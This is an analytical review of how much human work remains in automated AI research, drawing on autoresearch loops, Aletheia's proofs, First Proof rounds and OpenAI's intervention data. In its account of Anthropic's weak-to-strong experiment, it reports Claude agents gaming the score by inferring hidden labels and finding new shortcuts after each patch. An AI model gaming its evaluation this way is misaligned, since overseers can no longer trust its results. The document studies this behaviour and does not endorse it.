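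Hiring more people raises the number of agents a company can supervise, although its research then no longer counts as self-sustaining even in the weak sense. Hiring does much less to speed up a research cycle that has to wait a day for somebody's decision. A company could also have agents answer other agents' questions, but this saves human attention only if the supervising agents rarely need human help themselves.

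### Near-full and full automation

Anthropic argues that AI research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good "research taste", the judgment to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. People would spend most of their time on these decisions, and each person would direct far more work than before. If progress became 6.9 times as fast, a year's worth of it would take less than eight weeks. Governments and safety researchers would have very little time to react, even though people still made the most important decisions.

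Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

A speedup of 1.7 is large, but it is weak evidence that people are close to being unnecessary. If the formula is applied to overall progress, people could still be doing up to 59% of the original work, provided that AI does the rest almost instantly. Much larger speedups would be stronger evidence. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would eventually make progress 2,000 times as fast. By the same formula, people could then do at most 0.05% of the original work, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

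Newman doubted that so little human work would remain, because AI research also includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing large training runs and many other activities, some of which are bound to be harder to automate than others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that *AI 2027* defines its milestones by the AI's weakest relevant ability, so a "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people even at whichever task would otherwise hold the research back. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but said that with such broad definitions he might expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

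The tasks still left to humans are probably the hardest to automate. CSET notes that the tasks AI has automated so far may be unusually easy to describe and score, in which case rapid progress on them is weak evidence of progress on the rest. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect*, Africa (2026) makes a similar argument about alignment research. He sees the main bottleneck as turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and in March he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgment there within 18 months.

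The tasks left to people may also keep changing. In what CSET calls the "expanding pie" model, researchers repeatedly find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. AI might then automate all sixty-plus tasks on Epoch AI's list and still leave people with essential work.

On the other side, Anthropic argues that ideas big enough to change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In the discussion that Newman summarizes, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that programming tasks that take a person months also have vague goals and long stretches without an easily checked result. He argued that an AI that could complete such tasks would already have much of the judgment that people expect AI to acquire last. Greenblatt also expects AI to become able to do nearly all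 the remaining tasks at about the same time, except those that need vision or physical work.

Models' research taste has improved, at least in the cases people have found ways to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the answer from the best model available in November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the answer from the best model in April 2026 in 64%. However, at 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. To replace researchers, an AI would have to match their good decisions as well as avoid their bad ones.

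*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. It no longer seems safe to assume that people will keep an advantage in choosing experiments within a given problem. A self-sustaining research loop would also need to choose research programs whose value may not become clear for a year, and there is less evidence about how well AI does that.

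More data may not settle the disagreement soon. CSET found that people on both sides could explain away evidence against their view. One side treats an obstacle as a software problem that somebody will soon fix, and the other treats rapid progress as a faster approach to the next obstacle. Newman suggested watching which research tasks AI speeds up. If the range of tasks steadily widens, even if the speedups are modest, the last share is probably shrinking. If AI speeds up the same few tasks more and more while the rest need as much supervision as ever, the last share is probably hard to automate.

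Companies may also choose to keep some human work. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core challenge as automating AI research while keeping people part of the process. Amdahl's law would then limit the speedup. If every ten-day cycle originally included a day of human review, and the company kept that day, the cycle could never become more than ten times as fast.

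But a review of this kind slows research only as long as the company chooses to keep it, and CSET expects competition to push companies to automate as quickly as they can. If the agents did their part 100 times as fast and no longer needed the review, dropping it would raise the speedup from about 9 to 100, or to whatever the available computing power allowed. This could happen in a single day, without the agents gaining any new ability that an outside test could have detected.

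## Human-written task specifications

Before an "autonomous" research run begins, people usually decide what the agents will work on and how to recognize success. Agents would have to make both decisions themselves to replace an AI company's researchers. The more of the research people did while writing the task, the weaker the run is as evidence that agents could replace them.

### The parts of a specification

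Suppose a company's chatbot gives worse answers late in long conversations. A researcher who asks agents to find out why has already decided that the problem deserves computing power. If the researcher instead asks them to change how the model learns from long texts, he or she has also guessed the cause. A correct guess saves the agents much of the diagnosis, but a wrong one may lead them to spend a week on the wrong part of the system.

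The success measure determines which trade-offs the agents can make. If it counts only correct answers after the fiftieth message, the agents can raise their score with a method that makes earlier answers worse. The choice of data also matters, since agents that see only English conversations may find a method that fails in Japanese.

A baseline is an existing method that new ones have to beat. Almost any new method looks like progress next to a weak baseline, so somebody has to know the field well enough to pick a strong one. Baselines also tend to come with working code, which saves the agents effort and shows them what has worked before.

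Suggested directions range from "look at the training data" to a full list of experiments, which leaves the agents little to design.

The stopping rule determines who decides when a line of research is exhausted. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a coding agent that was told to search for easily interpretable prediction models until someone stopped it. The agent never had to judge whether more searching was worthwhile, although knowing when to give up is part of research taste.

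### From a single question to a ready-made score

Some published results began with very short specifications. In the exchange behind *Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (Feng, 2026), Tony Feng sent Google DeepMind's Aletheia only three queries. Eigenweights are constants in a formula that relates the volumes of certain geometric spaces to L-functions, which are central objects in number theory. Feng and two other mathematicians had defined them and calculated simple cases, but did not have a general formula. Feng first asked for the eigenweights of one family of symmetry groups, type A, and after a correct answer asked for types C and D, which Aletheia also got right. His only other contributions were helping to build Aletheia, rewriting its answers as a paper, and adding an introduction.

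The two follow-up queries involved little judgment. Types A to D are the standard families, earlier work had already settled type B, and Aletheia handled C and D with variants of the method it had used for A. An agent that could answer the first query could probably have worked through the rest of the list unprompted.

The first query, by contrast, required somebody to have developed the theory in which eigenweights appear, identified them as the missing constants, and seen that a general formula would be useful. The mathematicians also had reason to think that an AI could find it. Feng and colleagues recount that an internal test for AI models had included an easier case whose answer the mathematicians already knew. No model could solve it at first. When one eventually did, the mathematicians preferred its proof to their own and put it in their paper, and this encouraged them to give Aletheia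 the general problem.

Mathematicians posed the problem that Aletheia solved, but their question did not give away the solution. Aletheia used techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to them. Gemini Deep Think, an agent running on the same underlying model with similar computing power, failed on all three queries. The run is therefore good evidence that Aletheia could solve the problem, but almost no evidence that it could have found the problem on its own.

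A short question also leaves room for misreading. Feng and colleagues observed that Aletheia tends to choose whichever interpretation is easiest to answer. In their evaluation on the Erdős problems, 50 of its 63 technically correct answers did not address the question Erdős had meant. Wording a question so that it has only one reasonable interpretation is part of the human work.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) presents a Google system that takes an "initial problem" and returns a research paper with working code, without human intervention. Unlike Feng's queries, each problem in the tests came from a paper accepted at a leading machine learning conference, and the system was also given that paper's code. ScientistTwo reproduces the paper's main results, lists the weaknesses of its method, proposes fixes and keeps those that score better on the same benchmarks. It outperformed the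 published method on 86 of 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pulled up the average.

ScientistTwo wrote one part of its specification by choosing which weakness to attack. It also decided when to stop, within limits its developers had set. Each of the 107 human-written papers supplied a question that reviewers had considered worth publishing, the datasets, the measures, a strong baseline and the code to run it. The problems weren't a random sample, as 64 came from papers that one conference had selected as spotlights.

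A more detailed starting point may help an agent considerably. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that also begins with a published paper and its code. It lists a review score of 5.75 for the system's papers, compared with 3.30 for an earlier system that began with template code and 2.75 for one that began with a general idea. The three systems also differ in how complex a program they can work on, so the starting point may explain only part of the difference in scores.

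*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives the agent even less to decide about its aim. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released this loop in March. It divides the work among three files. A person edits the first, which contains instructions in plain English. The agent edits the second, which contains a small language model and its training code. Nobody edits the third, which contains the data preparation and the scoring. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score has improved. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

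The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. A lower score means the model predicts the text better. Language models process text in fragments, and counting per byte prevents the score from changing just because the fragments are a different size. The five-minute limit makes experiments comparable, but it also favors changes that help quickly over those that would help more in a longer training run. An agent that follows the instructions works with the metric and time limit that people chose for it.

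*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy later left the loop working on a small model for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments. About 20 changes improved the score. In a post quoted by the newsletter Creators' AI, Karpathy reported that all of them also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent had improved a program that a skilled researcher had already tuned, but Karpathy, not the agent, decided to test the changes on a larger model.

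Other researchers have adapted the loop, and their instructions can specify much of a task in a page. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reproduces one set of instructions that lists what the agent may change, forbids it to change the time limit or the scoring function, and explains when to treat a crash as a failed experiment. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) contains a template with blanks for the objective, the metric and what the agent may see of the validation data. A person could fill in the blanks in minutes if a metric worth optimizing already exists.

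When it does, the results can be useful outside the experiment. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that started with a program that gave no answers and built a method for aligning text with recordings of Quran recitation. The winning version did about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline that people had refined for months, and has replaced that pipeline in the application. The developers had presumably also learned what to measure during those months.

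Some descriptions of these loops are more careful than others. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) claims only that nobody intervened during the search, which started from public training recipes and used measurements outside the agents' control. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) calls its loop "open-ended" and "perpetual", but includes a proof that the loop converges to the best score attainable with the changes it can make. Such a loop will eventually run out of improvements unless somebody changes how it is scored or permits other kinds of change.

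### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment from April. It is the most informative experiment on how far agents can get with an outcome-gradable problem, meaning one with an automatic score. In the experiment, a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

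In the main experiment, both models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model, with 0.5 billion parameters, labeled the training examples, and the strong model, with 4 billion, learned from those imperfect labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and *S* is the strong model's accuracy when trained under the weak model's supervision. PGR is 0 when *S* equals *W* and 1 when *S* equals *C*. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that *S* was 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that *S* was 79.4%.

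Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' versions. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so adapt their methods to the test data. Even so, few people would expect another week of tuning to close a gap that large.

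People supplied most of what the agents needed in order to start:

| Part | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision, and a pair of models small enough to train in under two hours |
| Success measure | PGR, calculated by a remote service that kept the correct labels away from the agents |
| Data | Three datasets (chat, math and coding), with separate test sets |
| Baselines | Working code for earlier methods, tuned by hand |
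| Directions | A different, deliberately vague starting point for each agent |
| Tools | Functions for training models, a shared forum and storage for code |

The agents did the rest. They proposed hypotheses, designed cheap experiments to check them, analyzed the results and shared their findings with one another.

The success measure and the data took a lot of judgment. Wen and colleagues tried to remove any pattern that would let an agent score well without solving the problem. In the coding dataset, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty would not predict the answer. The agents found other shortcuts. Some used regularities in the data to guess the right labels without the weak model, and others worked out labels from changes in their scores. The researchers had not foreseen these shortcuts, and when they patched the setup,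 the agents found new ones.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The researchers also ran the main experiment on the chat data because it was the hardest of the three datasets to exploit. So people had to keep repairing the specification after the agents started work and decide which high scores counted. Without them, the agents might have spent much of their time improving a score that no longer measured weak-to-strong supervision.

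### The value of a vague direction

Wen and colleagues also tested how much the starting directions mattered. In one setting, each of nine agents was given its own direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. In the other, nine agents started without directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the undirected team scored almost triple the human baseline, which would be a little under 0.7.

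A few vague phrases therefore seem to have raised the score by nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although some of the difference could be chance because there was only one team in each setting. The researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods. Agents with directions kept exploring a wider range of families, while those without soon concentrated on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

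The directions probably helped more because they were varied than because people knew where the answer was. Agents succeeded with many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If variety mattered most, a program that assigned topics from a textbook's table of contents might have done nearly as well, and a company could replace this human input cheaply.

Some evidence suggests that Claude could not easily have replaced the people who wrote the directions. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the run, and the agents then made much less progress. The pool again leaned heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. Because these trials tested specific ideas, they don't show whether Claude could have written nine vague directions as useful as the ones people wrote.

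### Transfer beyond the specified task

The researchers next took two of the agents' methods from the chat data and applied them to math and coding, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on math but made coding results worse, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

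Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Both Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a test of the agents' best method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. They suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the model, and they tried only one simple way to get it. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether the best method would have worked.

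The choices in a specification can limit the results. People chose two small models and a chat dataset to make experiments fast and cheap, and the agents found methods that suited those models and that data. Wen and colleagues note that a method used in a product also has to run efficiently on the available hardware and fit the existing systems. The PGR did not measure either of these. Researchers who wanted to improve Claude would have to write another specification that covered these requirements, or find agents that could write one.

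### Employees receive tasks too

A human-written task is a weak objection to the claim that agents can do research, because most human researchers also spend much of their time on questions somebody else chose. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* compares its system with a student who starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on it. A supervisor who hands over a problem has not done the student's research, and the three queries likewise do not make the eigenweights formula Feng's own work.

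The objection is stronger when the question is whether research could continue without people. The supervisor is also a researcher, so if the whole research staff leaves, someone or something has to take over the supervisor's role.

Research can sustain itself in the weak sense while people still write the tasks, as long as a fixed number of people can write enough of them. Wen and colleagues do not report how long their setup took to build. If it had taken two people a month, or about 320 hours in total, each of the 800 agent-hours would have required 24 minutes of human time. Running the agents for a hundred times as long on the same task would reduce this to about 14 seconds, but only if there were still something left to find. Nam and colleagues found that the gains from refining ideas were largest in the first rounds and then shrank. If agents exhaust tasks faster, people have to write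 new ones more often.

### Is finding the problem the scarce part?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing a problem is a different kind of activity from solving one. It requires weighing theoretical importance against feasibility, cost and the field's needs, and much of this is hard to define formally. The paper argues that better scaffolding won't supply this judgment, because people choose the problem before the scaffolding is used.

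The main example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. AI systems can generate candidates with almost any property a researcher specifies, but someone still has to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is what currently holds such batteries back. Scientists also defined the problem that AlphaFold solved, which was predicting the shapes of proteins. They had stated it formally fifty years earlier, with a clear test of success.

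Bisht and colleagues also warn of the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. In an analysis they cite of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics by 4.63%. Wen and colleagues hope instead that agents will take over well-specified problems and give researchers more time for vague ones. The outcome will depend partly on whether companies reward people for working on problems without a score.

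An experiment in the same paper suggests that agents might choose fairly similar questions if people let them. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models the text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. The undirected Claude agents showed a similar lack of variety. But the experiment compared models only with one another, so it does not show that a group of human scientists would have proposed more varied hypotheses.

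It is less clear how far the argument applies to AI research. Bisht and colleagues limit their case to the natural sciences, where a single test can take months, and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. AI research falls in between. An autoresearch experiment takes five minutes, but a company may wait months to learn whether an idea improved its largest model.

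AI companies also already have a standing question to work on, which is how to make the next model more capable for the same money. Existing measures such as prediction error and benchmark scores partly specify it. An automated system might make progress on that question for a long time without being good at finding new ones. Anthropic notes that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. If people's help in framing problems is the scarce part of research, removing them could slow safety research more than it slows the development of more capable models.

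### Evidence that a system can specify its own research

A task specification can still depend on human decisions when an AI writes the words. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* quotes Karpathy's joke that the human-edited file in autoresearch was already "90% AI written". Karpathy still chose the task, the score and the time limit, which was harder than turning those choices into readable instructions.

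Feng and colleagues describe a case in which an AI contributed to the next research question, but only because people asked it to. After Aletheia solved one of Erdős's problems, mathematicians stated and proved a broader version themselves, then asked Gemini Deep Think for a further "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed one and gave a rough argument for it. The mathematicians decided the suggestion was worth pursuing, broadened the statement further and proved it rigorously.

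A company could test agents' ability to write task specifications more directly by giving them a broad aim, such as making models cheaper to train, and asking them for complete specifications. Experienced researchers would write their own for the same aim and budget. Identical teams of agents would carry out both sets. Some months later, judges who did not know who wrote each specification would compare the results on larger models. The company would have to run every specification the agents wrote, or a random sample, because if a person picked the best three out of twenty, the test would also measure that person's judgment.

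Success measures written by agents would need a separate test, given how often Claude found ways around the ones people designed. One team of agents could write a measure and another could try to raise the score without solving the problem. Evaluators could also plant a flaw in a specification to see whether the agents report it, fix it or exploit it.

The most relevant evidence for self-sustaining research would be how agents respond to a disappointing result. When the weak-to-strong method failed to help Claude Sonnet 4, people worked out what might have gone wrong and suggested that future agents test their ideas on several datasets. To write their own specifications, agents would have to draw such conclusions themselves and turn them into the next task.

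Bisht and colleagues suggest using public reviews of papers and research proposals to train this ability, since the reviews record people's judgments about which questions are worth the effort. Anthropic suggests that a good enough weak-to-strong method could help train Claude to plan research projects, with a weaker judge supervising a stronger planner. Such a method would first have to work well on more than the chat, math and coding data, and the one Anthropic tried on its own model made no measurable difference.

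## Steering, hints and approvals during a run

People can keep contributing after a run has started. Some watch for a week and only click "approve", while others send a single sentence that solves the problem. A company might describe either case as a run with a few interventions, but only the second gives much reason to doubt that the agents could have solved the problem alone.

### Six kinds of intervention

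Suppose again that agents are testing whether a small language model learns better when its training texts run from easiest to hardest. A researcher who follows the run could intervene in six ways:

- An approval gives permission to proceed: "Yes, take another 100 hours of chip time."
- A clarification explains what the task already meant: "By 'small' I meant under a billion parameters."
- A technical rescue gets a stalled run going again: the researcher clears a full disk and restarts the job.
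- A correction points out a mistake: "Some of your test texts are also in the training data."
- A hint supplies part of the solution or rules out a wrong path: "Sentence length is a poor guide to difficulty, so try counting rare words."
- A change of direction replaces one line of work with another: "Leave the ordering and see what happens if you remove duplicate texts."

Corrections, hints and changes of direction all steer the run. A clarification steers it only if the agents had misunderstood the task. An approval or a rescue lets the agents continue what they were doing, but refusing approval forces them to do something else, so it also counts as steering.

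It can be hard to tell a clarification from a hint. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI that makes its proof more rigorous after a reviewer asks about a technical point. They think the result could still count as autonomous if the full transcript is available and observers agree that the reviewer added no mathematical ideas. But on hard problems, only an expert can see which points are weak enough to ask about. One proof they examined used a formula that holds only under certain finiteness conditions, which the AI had not established. Asking "Why does the formula apply here?" would have led the AI to the flaw without adding a mathematical idea.

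### Approvals and contributions

If a researcher grants all 200 requests that a team of agents makes, the agents would have done the same research without asking. The approvals are evidence only that the developers built the system to ask, not that it needed a person. If each approval takes half an hour, the agents spend 100 hours waiting, which the company could avoid by changing a setting.

The case is less clear if the researcher refuses twenty of the requests. The run may have succeeded only because those refusals kept the agents from spending the whole budget on one bad idea.

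A hint of a few words can matter more than all the approvals together. Suppose agents have thought of 32 approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and each takes a day to test. Testing them one at a time in random order takes 16.5 days on average. If a researcher's hint narrows the list to four, the average falls to 2.5 days, a saving of two weeks. But the agents would have found the answer without the hint, and 32 teams working in parallel would have found it in a day.

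Now suppose the approach that works is not on the agents' list. They could test all 32 and still fail, and more computing power would help only if it led them to think of new approaches. A researcher who suggests the missing one supplies something the run needed. That hint might be as short as one pointing to an approach already on the list. A reader could not tell the two apart from a log that records only the messages, because the difference depends on what the agents would have tried next without the hint.

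### OpenAI's data on interventions

In its September post, OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers had given to agents by how long each would have taken a person. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but the agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks, so people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

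OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It is usually easy to tell whether an agent fixed a bug and much harder to tell whether it chose a sensible experiment, so the data probably cover routine engineering better than research judgment. The chart of success rates also omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which most likely affects the longest and rarest tasks. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

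The figure for interventions does not separate approvals from decisive hints, and even a good hint may only have saved time. For example, a researcher may steer an agent away from a dead end an hour before the agent would have noticed the problem itself. Comparing assisted tasks with unassisted ones would not show how much the interventions helped, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. The assisted tasks might then have a lower success rate even if every intervention helped.

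OpenAI later estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of this length without intervention in October, up from 13% in March. These figures are shares of all tasks, including failures, whereas "more than half" is a share of successes. If agents succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks and did 35 of those without intervention, then 25 of the 60 successes, or 42%, involved intervention. The rise since March could therefore reflect fewer interventions, fewer failures, or both.

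The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday does not measure independence either. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that the ratio includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. An agent that runs ten subagents for an hour adds at least ten hours to the total, whether or not a person is helping it. The minimal share of high-level planning in the agents' output does not measure independence either, because a change of direction takes only a few words.

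Agents seem to be taking over the work of fixing technical problems. OpenAI's staff told the company that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

In some fields, agents can already run for weeks without a person rescuing or correcting them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that proved 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a framework for proving that programs are correct. The run took about 380 hours, and a person only had to start it. One agent wrote each proof and submitted it to Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. If Coq rejected the proof, another agent received the error message and revised it. Aria needed no human corrections because Coq gave exact feedback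 after every mistake. Most AI research has no such checker, and an agent that misreads a noisy experiment may get no error message.

### The First Proof test

*First Proof* (2026) tested whether AI could solve research-level problems without an expert's help. A group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas (intermediate results used to prove larger ones), whose proofs they had not yet made public. AI systems had from February 5 to February 13 to solve them. The test covered only the last and most clearly specified stage of research, not finding the question or developing a framework for answering it. Under the rules, the AI was not to rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of a problem.

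Google DeepMind entered two versions of its agent Aletheia, A and B, with different underlying models. Feng and colleagues report that the team pasted in the questions word for word, then used a fixed prompt to have another model check the answers and write them up. Nobody intervened in between. Experts read the final proofs, but the team did not ask the agents to explain or expand anything.

In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI describes "limited human supervision" of an internal model that was still in training. Staff sometimes gave the model hints by suggesting that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them, which may have clarified the proofs or corrected them. Staff also passed messages between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some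 problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | OpenAI's model, with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | No answer | No answer | Not counted as correct |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| 4, 6 | No answer | No answer | Probably correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | Probably correct |
| 7 | Seriously flawed | Correct | Not counted as correct |
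| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts | Not counted as correct |
| 9, 10 | Correct | Correct | Probably correct |

The table gives each company's own assessment, based on experts' opinions. Aletheia A solved four problems and Aletheia B solved five, and together they solved six different problems. OpenAI thought five of its model's proofs were probably right, after withdrawing a claim about problem 2.

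On problem 5, Aletheia B used an outdated definition of a technical term. A one-line clarification would have prevented this, but a second run, by Aletheia A, used the modern definition without being prompted.

Problems 4 and 6 are the most useful for judging OpenAI's guidance, because neither version of Aletheia solved them. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the OpenAI model's success on them to training. The model could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start, and as training continued it solved problem 6 and then, two days later, problem 4. But the staff were learning too, so if they told a later version to retry a promising strategy, it had both more training and better guidance on where to look. OpenAI conceded that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

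OpenAI later published example prompts that "aim to simulate" its exchanges with the model. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. They had since devised a method that would produce similar results without human intervention, but had tried it on only one of the proofs. That test could show at most that one proof did not need the guidance, and whether the others needed it remained unknown.

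Problem 10 offers a better comparison. Two people solved it with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling many answers and combining the best parts. Aletheia A found an equally good solution by itself but used far more computing power. Like the hint that shortens a list of 32 approaches to four, the human help reduced the computation needed, and a system with more computing power could do without it.

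Human help had limits when the underlying model was weaker. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that public models could prove two of the ten lemmas before the test began. During the week of the test, amateurs and professional mathematicians built teams of public models that checked one another's work, but solved only one more lemma.

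### Later rounds without human help

The organizers ran the next round themselves so they would know exactly what people had contributed. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the autonomy of the February systems as "not verified" and that of the June systems as "near-guaranteed". The June systems ran on servers the organizers controlled, received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return their answers with no further interaction. At least one of the four systems earned a passing grade on seven problems.

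First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) again allowed each system one attempt at each question, with no further interaction. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, had answered nine of the ten questions correctly for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven by itself for $36.

The problems changed from round to round but did not obviously get easier. The maximum length of the human proofs rose from five pages in February to eight in June and twelve in October. For well-specified lemmas with proofs of this length, the best systems no longer need the kind of guidance that OpenAI's staff gave in February, so an intervention that one model needs may be unnecessary for its successor eight months later.

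Nobody knows whether an open problem has a short proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI models $300 of computing power for each problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. AI has solved many other open problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that human insight may have steered some of those efforts to an unknown degree. In October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. The low score on the Erdős problems may also be due to the budget or the choice of problems, so it is not evidence that the announced successes depended on hints.

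### One researcher's taste as a program

Experiments that remove human judgment from a research loop are rare. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, ran the same loop twice, once with a stored version of a researcher's taste and once without. The agents had to train a simulated four-legged robot to navigate around obstacles. The robot was trained at one obstacle density and tested at others, and success in the most crowded rooms counted two and a half times as much as success in the emptiest.

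An earlier version of the loop, modeled on Karpathy's autoresearch, had drifted toward small refinements of whatever already scored best. The new version required agents to write down a prediction before each experiment, along with the result that would refute it. Nobody could change these entries once the experiment had begun. In one of the two loops, agents could also consult "kkanbu", a program that stores a researcher's values, opinions and habits of reasoning and answers questions in that person's voice. They asked it what to search for in the literature, which experiment to propose, what to examine in the results and which analysis tools to keep.

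Over eleven lines of research, both loops refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and neither drifted. The loop without kkanbu produced the best trained policy (the network that steers the robot), but the loop with kkanbu explored more widely. Only the loop with kkanbu tried adjusting the robot's behavior at test time without retraining the network, which produced the study's highest absolute result. It also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the other loop had to keep relearning them.

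The researcher's taste changed where the agents looked but did not reliably improve the score. This is some evidence that such steering was unnecessary for the task people had set, and that a rule about writing down predictions corrected the drift. It is weaker evidence about research over many cycles, where an unusual direction might prove useful long after the experiment ends. Each loop ran only once, so chance may also explain which one found the best policy. A stored profile also can't do everything a live researcher can, such as watching the robot get stuck and thinking of something new.

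If a stored profile works well enough, though, a person could give their input once instead of repeatedly, at least until the research moves on and the profile goes out of date.

### Does quality fall under full automation?

Bisht and colleagues cite what they describe as a controlled study, in which the best scientific work came from people and AI working together, and quality declined under full automation. The study is *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, *Nature Biotechnology*, January 2026). Agents4Science was a conference at which AI systems were the main authors and reviewers.

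The effect of human help is hard to isolate at a conference, because the teams normally decide how much to give. A team that spends weeks guiding its agents may also have chosen a better question, discarded more failures and known the field better. Unless somebody assigned the amount of help at random, such differences between teams may explain the better papers as much as the help does. The work also dates from 2025 at the latest. It gives reason to expect that human involvement improved AI-written papers then, but it is weak evidence about what the systems of late 2026 need.

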